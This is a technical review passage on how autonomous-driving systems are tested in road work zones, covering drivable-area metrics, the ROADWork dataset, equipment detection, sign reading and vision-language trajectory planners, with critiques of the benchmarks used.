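The curb collision rate also has flaws. A car that barely moves touches few curbs, so when Li and colleagues set one planner's speed input to zero, its curb collision rate halved. Some labelled boundaries are safe to cross, and human drivers cross them, but the metric still counts these crossings as collisions.

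Straight roads also dominate the average. Blanking every camera image left one planner's overall contact rate unchanged at 3.8 percent. The rate rose from 9.1 to 17.6 percent in turns, which make up 13 percent of the samples, but fell on straight roads. The paper's table swaps the turn and straight-road columns, as its text and the weighted average confirm.

These are open-loop tests, in which the planner never controls the car. Each new plan starts from where the human driver was, so a small drift towards the verge cannot build up.

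### Drivable-area compliance

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark built from recorded drives, simulates a short stretch of driving. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes the procedure. The system plans a four-second path, a simulated controller follows it, and software compares the result with the map ten times a second. Drivable-area compliance requires the car's whole outline to stay within the mapped drivable area. The score for a scene in the first version is:

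score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5*EP* + 5*TTC* + 2*C*) / 12

*NC* stands for no at-fault collision and *DAC* for drivable-area compliance. *EP* measures progress along the route, *TTC* measures the time left before a possible collision, and *C* measures comfort. A scene with no collision, progress of 0.9 and full marks on the other measures scores 0.96. If the car leaves the drivable area, *DAC* is zero, which makes the scene's score zero regardless of the other measures.

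The second version also multiplies the score by compliance with driving direction and traffic lights, and adds a term for lane keeping. According to *SimWAM* (2026), it gives full marks on any term where the human driver scored zero. This makes sense when the driver had to cross the mapped edge to get around roadworks, but a system that crosses it in the wrong place in the same scene also avoids the penalty. A car that drives into a closed lane still counts as inside the drivable area if the map does not include the closure.

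*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) compares leading systems, partly using public leaderboards from April 2026. On the first version of NAVSIM, the best camera-based systems reached 98.9 percent drivable-area compliance, against 100 percent for human drivers, so they failed in about one four-second scene in 90. This rate can't be converted into failures per mile because NAVSIM selects challenging scenes. On a hard subset of the second version, the best camera-based system reached 97.6 percent from the recorded starting positions and 90.4 percent in a second stage, where it started from shifted positions with computer-generated images.

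Löwens and colleagues then removed the camera input from DrivoR, one of the systems that had reached 98.9 percent compliance, and its compliance fell to 85.6 percent. When they replaced the camera input with stored data from earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot, compliance rose to 98.5 percent. A system can therefore come within half a point of the best result without observing the current scene.

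Overlap between training and test places does not seem to explain DrivoR's performance with cameras. It scored slightly higher overall on Pittsburgh scenes after training without that city (42.7 compared with 39.0). The test is weak because it covers four seconds of mostly familiar road layout and supplies the car's initial speed and acceleration, which leaves little to detect. On Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark with longer routes and new camera images after each step, replacing the cameras with memory cut the share of completed routes from 30.5 to 9.5 percent.

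### Choosing a split, a threshold and a driving measure

How to split the data into training and test sets depends on where the car will drive. If its operational design domain includes new cities, testing on whole cities left out of training most closely matches deployment. For a shuttle on a fixed route, it is reasonable to test on places that also appear in the training data, as long as the road doesn't change.

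Changed roads need a separate test. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents KITScenes, a dataset that pairs some drives with outdated maps from before the road changed. Its training portion has 91 such scenes, covering 13.6 km. For ordinary mapping tests, KITScenes keeps training and test scenes at least 50 m apart and withholds the test maps so that developers cannot train on them.

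The distance threshold should be based on the clearance beside the car. In a work-zone lane narrowed to 10 feet (3.05 m), a centered car 1.9 m wide has (3.05 − 1.9) / 2, or about 0.57 m, on each side, and steering error uses up part of that. Of the three usual thresholds, only 0.5 m is small enough. An assessor should ask for boundary AP at the 0.5 m threshold alone, and for the largest gap between the predicted and true edge within the car's stopping distance.

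Drivable-area compliance is the stricter driving measure because it checks the car's whole outline and sets the score to zero after a violation. It requires a map that matches the road on the day of the drive, and it needs to be paired with a progress score so that standing still does not count as success. The developer should also run the test with the cameras blanked. If the score barely changes, the test cannot show whether the system detects road edges.

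## Recognising a work zone and reading its signs

The benchmarks for road edges barely test work zones. *Supplemental Material for ROADWork*, by Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, reports that only 19 of the 1,000 drives in nuScenes, one of the two main datasets used in these benchmarks, pass through work zones. A network could fail on all 19 and lower its score, averaged over drives, by only about 2 percent. Networks also train on such datasets, so they learn from few examples of work zones, and the labels often omit work-zone equipment. Waymo's public dataset has no categories for work-zone objects, and Cityscapes, a German dataset, has one.

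### What makes a scene a work zone

Ghosh and colleagues define a work zone as activity on the road, marked by particular objects and people, that redefines the road network and its traffic rules. A cone in a parking lot does not meet this definition because it changes nothing for drivers. To sort large numbers of images, the researchers used a simpler rule that counts an image as showing a work zone if it contains at least three work-zone objects, from at least two categories, that together cover at least 10 percent of the picture.

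That rule works for sorting, but a car that relied on it would recognise a work zone too late. In the earlier example of a camera image 1,920 pixels wide, a standard drum 50 m away is about 15 pixels wide and 30 tall. If the image is 1,080 pixels high, the drum fills about 0.02 percent of it, so even a full taper of drums at that distance would fill far less than 10 percent.

Cities differ in which devices they use as well as in how the devices look. The table shows how many objects people labelled in five of ROADWork's 18 cities.

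| City | Cones | Drums | Tubular markers | Vertical panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6,332 | 471 | 1,328 | 6,906 |
| Boston | 1,565 | 594 | 3,591 | 13 |
| Detroit | 231 | 1,042 | 304 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 1,326 | 2 | 211 | 0 |
| Phoenix | 81 | 0 | 3 | 245 |

The cities contributed different numbers of images, so only the proportions of devices within each row are informative. A network trained on images from San Francisco would have almost no examples of drums, the most common of these four devices in the Detroit images.

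Signs are even less uniform, because crews word some of them for a single site. One sign in the dataset is a notice that a Burger King is closed during construction, which matters only to a car going there. Others give instructions meant for pedestrians or delivery drivers, which a self-driving car should not follow.

The rules can also change while the objects stay the same. In one recorded sequence, a worker holds up a STOP paddle while a truck passes, then turns it to SLOW. A detector that outputs only "worker" and "sign" gives the same result both times, although the car should wait at STOP and go at SLOW.

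### How the ROADWork dataset was built

Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ROADWork*, published the current version of the dataset and its results. They collected 9,650 labelled images in three stages:

1. They drove around Pittsburgh with a smartphone and took 2,338 images, which they used to train their first networks.
2. They searched 45 million video frames that a Michelin subsidiary had recorded for road inspections. Software picked out about 100,000 candidates, from which people selected 5,078 varied images, or about one frame in 9,000.
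3. They used the resulting detectors to find 969 work-zone images in two existing datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary, and added 1,265 from other drives, including rural roads, a commuter bus, bad weather and night.

The first two stages cover about 5,000 work zones. The number is an estimate because the researchers counted all images within 20 m of each other as one work zone, even if they were taken months apart.

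People outlined objects in 15 categories: cones, drums, tubular markers, vertical panels, barricades, barriers, fences, temporary signs, message boards, arrow boards, workers, work vehicles, work equipment, police officers and police vehicles. A further category holds everything else. They outlined 20,261 cones but only 831 arrow boards and 266 message boards. Labels on the 8,242 signs record 62 kinds of picture and 360 different texts, and each arrow board is labelled with the direction it shows.

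Each image also has tags for weather, time of day and type of closure, and a short description of the scene. One person wrote all the descriptions in a fixed vocabulary, with sentences such as "Lane shift by drums on right side of road."

The dataset also contains 4,375 thirty-second videos, from which software recovered the path the car had taken. The software matches buildings and other fixed features across frames to calculate where the camera was in each one, using Google Street View images of the same place to set the scale in metres. It then projects the later camera positions onto the road surface and draws them in the earlier frames as a line showing where the car was about to drive. This produced paths for 129,017 frames from 1,936 sequences. Nobody has to draw the paths by hand, but each one records only the route that one driver chose.

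### Detecting the equipment

Ghosh and colleagues first tested open-vocabulary detectors, which are networks trained on images and text that can search for any object a user names. Such a network could in principle find an arrow board without special training. The table compares three general-purpose networks with detectors trained on ROADWork. The scores are AP, measured on object outlines instead of boxes. The last column splits temporary signs by their pictures, giving 49 categories in total.

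| Network | Trained on ROADWork | AP, all objects | AP, small objects | AP, 49 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMG-LLaVA | no | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenSeeD | no | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Detic | no | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | yes | 29.9 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| Mask DINO | yes | 36.4 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| Mask DINO with extra video labels | yes | 39.0 | 22.1 | 32.8 |

The 2024 version of the paper reported about 30 for detectors trained on the data. The 2025 version's headline gain of 32.2 is the difference between Mask DINO and Detic. Mask R-CNN dates from 2017, so its lead over much larger general-purpose networks comes from the training data, not a better design. Results from Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, support this explanation, as it scored 6.6 for boxes before training on ROADWork and 37.9 after.

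The scores for small objects matter most for early warning. In benchmarks, an object usually counts as small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels. In the example camera, a 28-inch cone is 32 pixels tall at about 37 m, so it counts as small at any greater distance. A car at 65 mph covers those 37 m in 1.3 seconds.

Some low-effort methods helped. Software carried the human-drawn outlines forward through the next 60 video frames and kept every tenth frame, which added 11,959 training images and raised the score by 2.6 points. Pasting cut-out examples of signs into other training images raised Mask R-CNN's score on the 49 categories from 17.6 to 25.0. Replacing human outlines with ones from the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for tracing objects, lowered Mask R-CNN's score from 29.9 to 24.7, even when people supplied the boxes. The score for arrow boards, the most important signs for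 a driver to understand, fell by 26.9 points.

A car also has to detect ordinary traffic. When one detector was trained on both Cityscapes and ROADWork categories, its score on Cityscapes fell from 40.3 to 35.3, and a specialised method recovered only 2 of those points. One reason is that each dataset leaves the other's objects unlabelled, so a car in a ROADWork image can count as background during training. Grounding DINO avoided this loss, scoring 34.2 on Cityscapes before training on ROADWork and 34.4 after.

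### Moving to another city

To measure the effect of local equipment, Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on images from Pittsburgh alone and tested it on all cities. Adding the other cities to the training data one at a time raised its score by 7.4 points in total. Each added city also brought more images, which may explain some of the gain.

A second experiment tested what happens when a developer has images from new cities but no labels for them. Adaptation methods, which try to learn the new appearance from the unlabelled images, improved little on a detector trained only in Pittsburgh. Compared with a detector trained on labels from every city, the best-known method scored 5.4 points lower on cones, 12.6 on drums, 13.8 on barricades and 20.7 on vertical panels, when a match required only half overlap. This is evidence for labelling some local work zones before launching in a new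 city.

### Reading temporary signs

Finding a sign and reading it are separate tasks. Ghosh and colleagues tested Glass, a network built to find and read text in photographs, along with two general vision-language models. They evaluated the output with an edit score, based on how many characters have to change to correct the text, and word accuracy, which counts only words that are entirely correct. In one image, Glass read "Keep Right" as "Keep Bight", losing the word that gives the direction. With one wrong character out of ten, the edit score is 90 percent, but word accuracy is only 50 percent.

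| Reader | Edit score | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.3 | 11.9 |
| Glass, whole image | 65.4 | 56.0 |
| Glass, enlarged crops of signs | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| Glass, whole image, small signs only | 19.6 | 13.2 |
| Glass, enlarged crops, small signs only | 81.3 | 32.3 |

The work-zone detector finds each sign and passes an enlarged crop of it to Glass. This more than doubles word accuracy on small signs, but Glass still gets two thirds of their words wrong. Small signs are mostly distant, so the car often can't read the text until it has little time to respond.

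The general models' low scores are harder to interpret. Gemini's output contained 94 percent of the characters on the signs, but only 15 percent of the characters it produced were correct. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the poor results to the models failing to locate the text, so some of the extra characters may come from shop names and other writing in the scene. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

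Customers of a commercial system have posted videos of similar misses. In one, the car's display omits a DETOUR sign with a left arrow. In another, the display omits an arrow board, and the planned path does not move to the right. These videos show that such failures occur outside benchmarks, but not how often.

### Reading temporary speed limits

A temporary speed limit applies only inside the work zone, so a car has to recognise both the sign and the zone. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises both with one camera and a small onboard computer.

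The detector, trained on ROADWork, detects four groups of cues: signs, cones and similar devices, construction vehicles, and workers. The system takes the highest confidence in each group and averages the four to get a score. If it detects a cone at 0.9, a sign at 0.8, a work vehicle at 0.7 and no workers, the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0) / 4 = 0.60.

When this score exceeds 0.45, a second network, CLIP, rates how well the whole image matches the phrase "active construction site". The combined score is 0.6 times the detector's score plus 0.4 times CLIP's, so a detector score of 0.6 and a CLIP score of 0.9 give 0.72. The system then smooths the combined score by adding 0.3 times each new value to 0.7 times the previous smoothed value. It reports that the car is inside a work zone when the smoothed score reaches 0.70, and that the car is leaving when it drops to 0.45. The gap between the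 two thresholds prevents the output from flickering. Starting from zero, a steady combined score of 0.72 would take 11 frames to reach the entry threshold, or about 0.7 seconds at the system's 15 frames per second.

This design correctly does not trigger on the cone in the parking lot, because one group of cues can contribute at most 0.25. For the same reason, it would not trigger on a lane closed with cones alone, however many there were.

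In 490 ROADWork videos, the system detected 96.5 percent of the passages through work zones, and 68.7 percent of its reports were correct. Any overlap in time, however brief, counted as a detection. The reported start of a work zone, which matters most for a speed limit, was off by 4.7 seconds on average, or about 137 m at 65 mph. The system correctly labelled 64.5 percent of frames as outside, approaching, inside or exiting a work zone, and did worst on approaching and exiting.

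The detector's training images and the test videos both come from ROADWork, so the test gives little indication of how well the detector performs elsewhere. The paper also reports overall F1-scores of 87 and 91 percent for other runs, which are higher than the 80 percent implied by the precision and recall above. An assessor should rely on the lower figure until the detector has been tested on separate data.

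Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues tested speed-sign reading on about 35 minutes of their own driving, with 39 printed signs for 25 or 55 mph. The system reported a limit only after tracking a sign for at least 15 frames and getting the same reading in at least 80 percent of them. It read 21 signs correctly, missed 18 and made one false report, for a precision of 95.45 percent and a recall of 53.85 percent. It never read a wrong number. Many of the misses occurred in night rain or heavy fog. Because crews repeat the signs, in nine of the ten clips the system still read at least one.

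Electronic message boards were harder to read. The system read all three boards that the camera captured clearly and none of the four that came out blurred or incomplete. The lamp flicker that can make an arrow board look dark can also leave parts of letters missing from the image. Combining neighbouring frames made the text easier for people to read, but the software still could not read it reliably.

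The system applies only speed limits it has detected. This keeps it from inventing a limit, but if it misses a sign for a lower limit, it keeps the previous, higher one. The test included only 39 signs and seven message boards, so it shows the kinds of errors to expect but gives at best a rough idea of how often they occur.

### Describing the scene and predicting a path

A list of objects does not show which side of the road they close, so Ghosh and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could describe a work zone. Their main score, SPICE, rates from 0 to 100 how closely the objects, properties and relations in a generated description match those in the human one.

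LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 9.9 on one text measure before training on ROADWork and 42.7 after. The trained model still described objects that were not there. Adding the work-zone detector's output to its prompt reduced these errors and raised the score to 46.6, and a perfect list of objects raised it to 49.9. Larger models did not solve the problem. A version with 34 billion parameters and no ROADWork training scored 9.3 on METEOR, another text measure, slightly below the small model's 11.0.

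Part of the gain from training probably comes from learning the style of the reference descriptions. These are terse and use a fixed vocabulary, so a correct but wordy answer scores badly. After training on ROADWork, LLaVA also improved on a general captioning test, which the researchers attribute to its shorter sentences. Models without this training therefore understand more than their low scores suggest.

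The last task was to predict where to drive. Ghosh and colleagues placed 20 evenly spaced points along each recovered path. They gave the image and the first five points to a network called YNet, which had to predict the last point, or goal, and the 14 points in between. One version identified objects with a network trained on Cityscapes, and the other used a network trained on ROADWork. The table shows the share of predictions within a given angle of the true position, as seen from the camera.

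| Largest error | Goals, Cityscapes | Goals, ROADWork | Paths, Cityscapes | Paths, ROADWork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 43.7% | 53.6% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| 1° | 63.5% | 73.8% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| 2° | 79.0% | 85.9% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| 5° | 89.6% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 97.3% |

Both versions trained on the same paths, so the gain comes from recognising work-zone objects. That gain supports using detection results in planning, but the absolute scores are less reassuring than they look. A sideways error of 2 degrees is 1.75 m at 50 m, or about half a lane, and even in the better version 14 percent of goals were off by more than 2 degrees. The scores barely reflect errors along the road, because half a degree can move a point from 50 m to 73 m ahead, as in the earlier braking example. YNet also received the first quarter of the correct path. On sharply curved paths, where a work zone is most likely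 to require steering, only 38.4 percent of goals were within half a degree.

YNet sometimes chose the vehicle ahead as its goal, could not represent all the possible exits from an intersection, and failed in heavily blocked work zones. In one sequence it predicted a path through work-zone objects and corrected the path only when the car was closer. The test does not involve controlling a car, unlike the tests of some planning systems in the next section.

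### Night, bad weather and other countries

Most of ROADWork's images show US roads in daylight and fair weather, and most of the results above come from networks trained on the first two stages. The smaller third-stage collections give some indication of how well Mask DINO performs elsewhere.

| Test images | Number | AP |
|---|---|---|
| ROADWork's own test set | | 36.4 |
| Pittsburgh, with rain, fog, snow and night | 157 | 38.0 |
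| US rural roads and highways, day and night | 308 | 30.1 |
| Pittsburgh bus, front camera | 272 | 29.4 |
| Pittsburgh bus, side cameras | 528 | 32.6 |
| BDD100K, US | 411 | 29.1 |
| Mapillary, worldwide | 558 | 21.6 |

The score of 38.0 is not good evidence that darkness and rain are harmless, because the test set is small, comes from the city with the most training images, and mixes conditions that should be scored separately. Ghosh and colleagues also used detectors trained on ROADWork to help find these images. A work zone that the detectors missed completely in fog would be less likely to enter the test set, so all the scores for the third stage are probably too high.

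A work zone looks different at night in ways that a system cannot learn from daytime images. The reflective bands on a drum shine in the headlights while the rest of it disappears. Reflective clothing, which has been studied in separate controlled tests, can change a worker's outline. ROADWork also relies mostly on single smartphone cameras, has no lidar data, and does not measure how accurately a system places a cone in three dimensions.

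The drop to 21.6 on Mapillary suggests that other countries' equipment is harder to detect, although different cameras and image quality may account for part of it. Detecting the equipment is also not enough, because the rules differ between countries too. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested vision-language models on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about traffic scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. The models had to infer the country from the images. The main results are given by country and type of question, with no separate figures for work zones, so they are only indirect evidence about work zones.

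Accuracy varied widely between countries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0 percent of perception questions correctly for the US and 16.4 percent for Japan. Supplying the relevant local rule raised the Japanese score to 82.4 percent, so the model had often detected the sign but failed to interpret it correctly. The multiple-choice format also makes correct answers easy to guess. Another model, InternVL3-8B, scored 61.0 percent overall with the images and 48.5 percent without them.

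A developer could use satellite positioning to select the right country's rules, but Ma and colleagues found that accuracy fell noticeably when the models were given a rule that did not match the scene. Temporary signs are a further difficulty because their instructions may apply to one street for one week, and no national rulebook will contain them.

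## Working out the temporary path

The planner needs one path, but in a work zone the old lines, the temporary lines, the cones, the signs and the stored map can each imply a different one. A car can therefore detect the cones and read the signs without being able to determine where to drive.

### When lines, cones and the map disagree

Suppose a crew moves the centre of a lane 6 feet to the left, narrows the lane to 10 feet and stands cones along its right edge. The old paint is still visible and the map hasn't been updated, so both indicate the old lane centre, while the cones indicate one 6 feet to the left. A planner that averages the two positions steers for a point 3 feet left of the old centre. But the cones stand only 1 foot left of it (6 − 10/2), so a car 6.2 feet wide would hit them. The midpoint between two lanes is usually not a lane, so the planner has to choose one or the other.

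Taking a majority vote doesn't work either. The map matches the old paint because the mapmaker recorded that paint, so the two are one piece of evidence.

Traffic rules generally favour the temporary cue. In the situations Ma and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, a driver in China who meets cones beside old lane markings should follow the temporary guidance, and in the UK temporary rules override the default markings. In the US example, the driver should obey a flagger.

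To apply such a rule, a system has to identify which lines are temporary, and their colour depends on the country. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) simulates work zones under six regional standards, with temporary lines in yellow, orange or white. A network that has learned to give yellow lines priority over white ones would be wrong in the US, where a yellow line normally separates opposing traffic.

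Some developers hand-code the priority. Sahu and colleagues' planner normally steers for the midpoint between the predicted lane lines when they form a plausible pair. Within 25 m of a detected work zone, it follows the network's predicted path instead. A car covers that distance in 2.8 seconds at 20 mph, the speed used in their tests, but in only 0.9 seconds at 65 mph. If the network misses the work zone, the car keeps centring itself between the old lines.

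### A row of cones as obstacles or as a boundary

Under the FHWA spacing guidance described earlier, devices are about 65 feet apart in a taper and 130 feet apart along a straight closure where the speed limit is 65 mph. Spacing grows in proportion to the speed limit, so a car driving at the limit passes a device every 0.7 seconds in a taper and every 1.4 seconds along a straight closure, whatever the limit is.

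Now take a planner that treats each drum as a separate obstacle and searches for a path that touches none of them. To slip through the straight row, a car 1.9 m wide has to move sideways by its own width plus the 0.46 m width of a drum, or 2.36 m, within one gap. If it accelerates sideways for half the time and back for the other half, the acceleration it needs is

*a* = 4*d* / *t*²

where *d* is the sideways distance and *t* is the time in the gap. At 65 mph the car crosses the 130-foot gap in 1.36 seconds and needs 5.1 m/s², which is a violent swerve. At 30 mph it has 2.95 seconds and needs only 1.1 m/s², about the same as an ordinary lane change. (The car's length makes both figures somewhat higher.) The planner has then found a collision-free route into an empty lane. If its scoring rewards progress, that route may beat waiting to merge.

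The taper is tighter because its drums overlap across the width of the lane. When 13 drums close a 12-foot lane, each stands 1 foot farther into the lane than the one before. Each drum is 1.5 feet wide, so a car that drives straight ahead hits one. The car can still weave between two drums if it slows down enough.

A planner that joins the drums into a boundary rejects all these routes, because every path into the closed lane crosses the line. Joining the drums correctly is hard because neighbouring drums in a row can be 130 feet apart, while the cones on either side of an open lane may be only 10 or 12 feet apart. Software that joins the nearest devices could therefore block the open lane and leave the closed one open, so it also needs to consider how the devices line up. In *SAGE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) count devices as a taper only when at least four on one side form a line at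 an angle to the car's heading.

This illustrates how a car could detect every drum and still enter a closure. It is not the established cause of any incident. Waymo robotaxis have driven between cones into closed areas, but a missed detection or a wrong priority could cause the same behaviour.

### Results from recorded video

Researchers have evaluated most work-zone planners only with open-loop tests on recorded images. The planner draws a path on an image, and software compares it with the path a human drove. Most of these tests use ROADWork, whose paths have no timestamps, so the scores don't measure speed or braking.

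Predicted paths are usually scored by average displacement error, the mean distance in pixels between the predicted points and the human driver's, and final displacement error, the distance at the last point. The same error in pixels is a larger physical distance farther from the camera. With the focal length of 2,059 pixels that Liu and colleagues use for ROADWork, a sideways error of 10 pixels is 5 cm at 10 m and 24 cm at 50 m.

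#### Failures of vision-language models

Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested three general-purpose vision-language models and three made for driving. They counted a predicted trajectory as a failure if its average error exceeded 50 pixels and its final error exceeded 100. Depending on the model, 70 to 82 percent of work-zone scenarios had failures in more than half of their images, although the abstract gives an overall figure of 68 percent.

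The researchers then took the scenes in which every model failed and converted each into a graph of objects and their positions. They used software to group similar graphs and checked the groups by hand, which produced eight patterns. The table gives the six models' mean final error in pixels, and the error of REACT-Drive, the planner the researchers built in response.

| Pattern | What the car should do | Six models | REACT-Drive |
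|---|---|---|---|
| Dense drums or cones on the sidewalk | Keep to the lane centre | 318 | 122 |
| Dead-end road | Turn to avoid the work zone | 550 | 110 |
| Large work vehicles nearby | Keep to the lane centre, go around the work | 238 | 118 |
| Borrowing another lane | Go around the work, return to the original lane | 326 | 38 |
| Lane shift | Drive through, return to the lane centre | 392 | 146 |
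| Overreaction to signs | Follow the sign, return to the lane centre | 308 | 83 |
| Accelerating through the exit | Follow the car in front | 329 | 69 |
| Turning through the work zone | Drive through, follow the lane centre | 514 | 127 |

The errors were largest where the car had to turn or shift away from its normal course. But the models also made errors when cones stood harmlessly on the sidewalk, and they overreacted to signs. Simply giving cones and signs more weight would probably reduce the errors on turns and shifts but make the models overreact more often.

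REACT-Drive stores corrections for known failures. A vision-language model receives an image showing the failed path and the correct one, and fills in a few rules, such as which side to pass on and whether to return to the original lane. It then writes code that marks part of the road as blocked and picks a destination. Software checks that the destination is close to the road and to the human driver's end point. If it is not, the model tries again. The system stores the code once it passes or the attempts run out. On the road, the system would look up the most similar stored case and run its code, which takes 0.58 seconds.

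REACT-Drive's average error over the eight patterns was 54.7 pixels, compared with about 146 for Qwen2.5-VL alone. One table in the paper lists the 54.7 as REACT-Drive's result with Qwen2.5-VL, but another lists it as the result with GPT-4o and gives 86.5 with Qwen2.5-VL. REACT-Drive therefore reduced Qwen2.5-VL's error by a factor of either 2.7 or 1.7. Collisions did not fall in every case. When borrowing a lane, 17 percent of REACT-Drive's paths hit something, compared with an average of 12 percent for the six models.

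The method also depends on its database containing a similar failure. When the database had no turning examples, the final error on turns was 275 pixels, compared with 127 when it covered all eight patterns. The "physical" experiment used 100 images from 15 other work zones, on which REACT-Drive's average error was 64 pixels and GPT-4o's was 128. Liao and colleagues never let REACT-Drive steer a car because they considered that too dangerous.

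#### Training a model to give reasons

In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the model itself, reasoning that vision-language models detect cones but do not connect them to the right manoeuvre. Separate vision networks first listed the objects in each ROADWork image, with their positions and rough distances. A large language model then used the list to write a short explanation of the human driver's choice, giving the decision and then its main causes.

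Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was then trained on 14,331 images with these reasons. In use, it receives three video frames and the first five points of the path, and outputs a reason, a steering direction and the next 15 points. A final round of training rewarded it when the path curved in the direction it had stated. The table gives results on 2,032 images from separate video clips.

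| Version | Average error, pixels | Final error, pixels | Paths hitting an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no work-zone training | 18.05 | 49.83 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.2, no work-zone training | 16.09 | 47.23 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on paths only | 12.10 | 42.34 | 14.7% |
| With reasons | 11.87 | 41.47 | 12.3% |
| With reasons and steering direction | 11.01 | 38.35 | 11.5% |
| With the consistency reward as well | 10.68 | 35.87 | 7.0% |

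Ordinary training on work-zone paths produced about four fifths of the reduction in average error. Adding reasons alone reduced the error by only another 0.23 pixels. The later steps had more effect on collisions, which fell by half.

However, a model that states "steer left" and then steers left into the closed side still earns the full reward, because the reward checks only for consistency. After the last round, the stated direction matched the path in every test image, but 7 percent of the paths still hit an obstacle.

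WorkDrive's 10.68 pixels can't be compared with REACT-Drive's 54.7, because REACT-Drive plans the path from the start and its test patterns came from scenes where all the models had failed. WorkDrive starts with five correct points. Jiang and colleagues describe these points as recent motion, but Liu and colleagues explain that the points start where the camera took the image, so they are the first part of the path the car was about to drive.

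#### Choosing among candidate paths

Liu and colleagues' system first proposes possible paths and then chooses one. One network proposes 60 paths based on the visible road surface, and another proposes 60 that also account for the work-zone equipment. In 87 percent of 2,306 ROADWork scenes, at least one of the 120 candidates had an average error below 10 pixels. The best candidate's error averaged 6.0 pixels, but the error of the one that a geometric ranking selected averaged 12.9. More than half of the selected path's error therefore came from not choosing the best candidate.

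To improve the choice, a vision-language model draws its own path, and the software ranks the candidates by how close they are to it. The combined score is

score = 0.7 × geometric rank + 0.3 × model rank

with both ranks scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A candidate that is first on geometry but 61st for the model scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 60/119 = 0.15. One that is tenth on geometry and second for the model scores 0.7 × 9/119 + 0.3 × 1/119 = 0.06 and wins. The software then checks the winner for contact with equipment, entry into the work space and ending on the closed side, and may replace it with a nearby candidate that passes.

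The model's own path was not a safe substitute for this procedure. When the model labeled a side as closed, the label matched the human description 92.7 percent of the time, but 2.25 percent of the model's paths ended on the closed side. The full system reduced that to 0.69 percent. The model could therefore succeed at one of the five stages where a failure can arise, relating the cones to their surroundings, and still fail at another, acting on the result.

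| Planner | Average error, pixels | Final error, pixels | Serious violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the car's current motion | 21.5 | 59.8 | 6.6% |
| Impromptu VLA, adapted to ROADWork | 17.3 | 52.2 | 5.2% |
| SAGE, geometric ranking only | 12.9 | 34.6 | 2.7% |
| SAGE, full system | 11.8 | 30.5 | 1.7% |

A serious violation here means hitting an object, running too far into the work space or entering the area around the cones. Impromptu VLA, an open driving model that turns images and text into a path, avoided only about a fifth of the violations that came from continuing the car's current motion. Most of the test is easy, since continuing on the same course caused no violation 93 percent of the time (first row). The full SAGE system still committed a violation in 24 percent of the 137 scenes where staying on course caused one.

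The test also assumes that the model's answer is available immediately, but the complete answer takes about 3.1 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 90 m. The geometric ranking can supply a path in the meantime, but that path lacks the model's correction.

Liu and colleagues' check can also miss paths that cross a row of cones. It expands the image box around each device by about 1 percent of the image width but does not join the boxes. The boxes around distant devices overlap, but the gap between two drums near the car stays open. A path through that gap passes the check unless it ends on the side the model has marked as closed. Xie and colleagues likewise count a collision only when a path meets the box around an obstacle. An assessor should therefore ask whether a low collision rate counts paths that cross the line between cones.

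Xie and colleagues recorded 32 km of driving through one motorway work zone and compared two planners, UniAD and VAD. VAD, which represents the scene as lines, had fewer collisions, and its advantage grew for points farther ahead. Training on real recordings improved planning more than training on simulated ones, though adding simulated scenes to real ones helped. Training and test recordings came from the same 6 to 7 km of road, so these results are weak evidence of how the planners would perform in a new work zone.

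For *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, Zhang, Ergan and Sunesh (2026) collected 1,183 work-zone segments from 33 people in a driving simulator and recorded where they looked. Their network reduced the average error by 7.2 percent and the final error by 13.2 percent compared with the best earlier method on each measure. Both measures count only the best of six predicted paths, so they leave out errors in picking the right path, which caused more than half of the error in SAGE's geometric ranking.

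### Driving in a simulator that reacts

In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a simulated car, so each steering error changes what the cameras capture next. The simulator benchmark Bench2Drive includes a construction obstacle, but Xie and colleagues point out that such benchmarks reduce work zones to one default scenario with generic equipment. Sahu and colleagues built 76 work-zone layouts in Bench2Drive's format, with merges, exits, detours and forks. They ran each layout in clear weather, fog and a storm, for 228 routes.

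Their planner, BoundaryFormer++, predicts lane lines, work-zone boundaries and up to two driving paths in a single network. The boundaries are separate outputs, which addresses the problem of the cone row. Each curve has 38 points between 1.5 and 100 m ahead. The researchers trained the network on simulated images from two towns and later adapted it to 5,178 real images from four drives. The table gives F1-scores for the camera version. A curve counts as correct if it is within 0.5 m of the true one on average.

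| Test images | Lane lines | Work-zone boundaries | Driving paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated towns used in training | 97 | 72 | 97 |
| Four other simulated towns | 52 | 17 | 40 |
| Real night drive, after training on three other drives | 90 | 51 | 99 |

Work-zone boundaries were the hardest output in every test. Part of the drop in scores in new towns came from low confidence rather than wrong positions. In one town, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the boundary score from 8 to 36 without changing any curve. The score of 99 for real driving paths is probably due to simple routes, since Sahu and colleagues note that the real paths are easier than the simulated ones.

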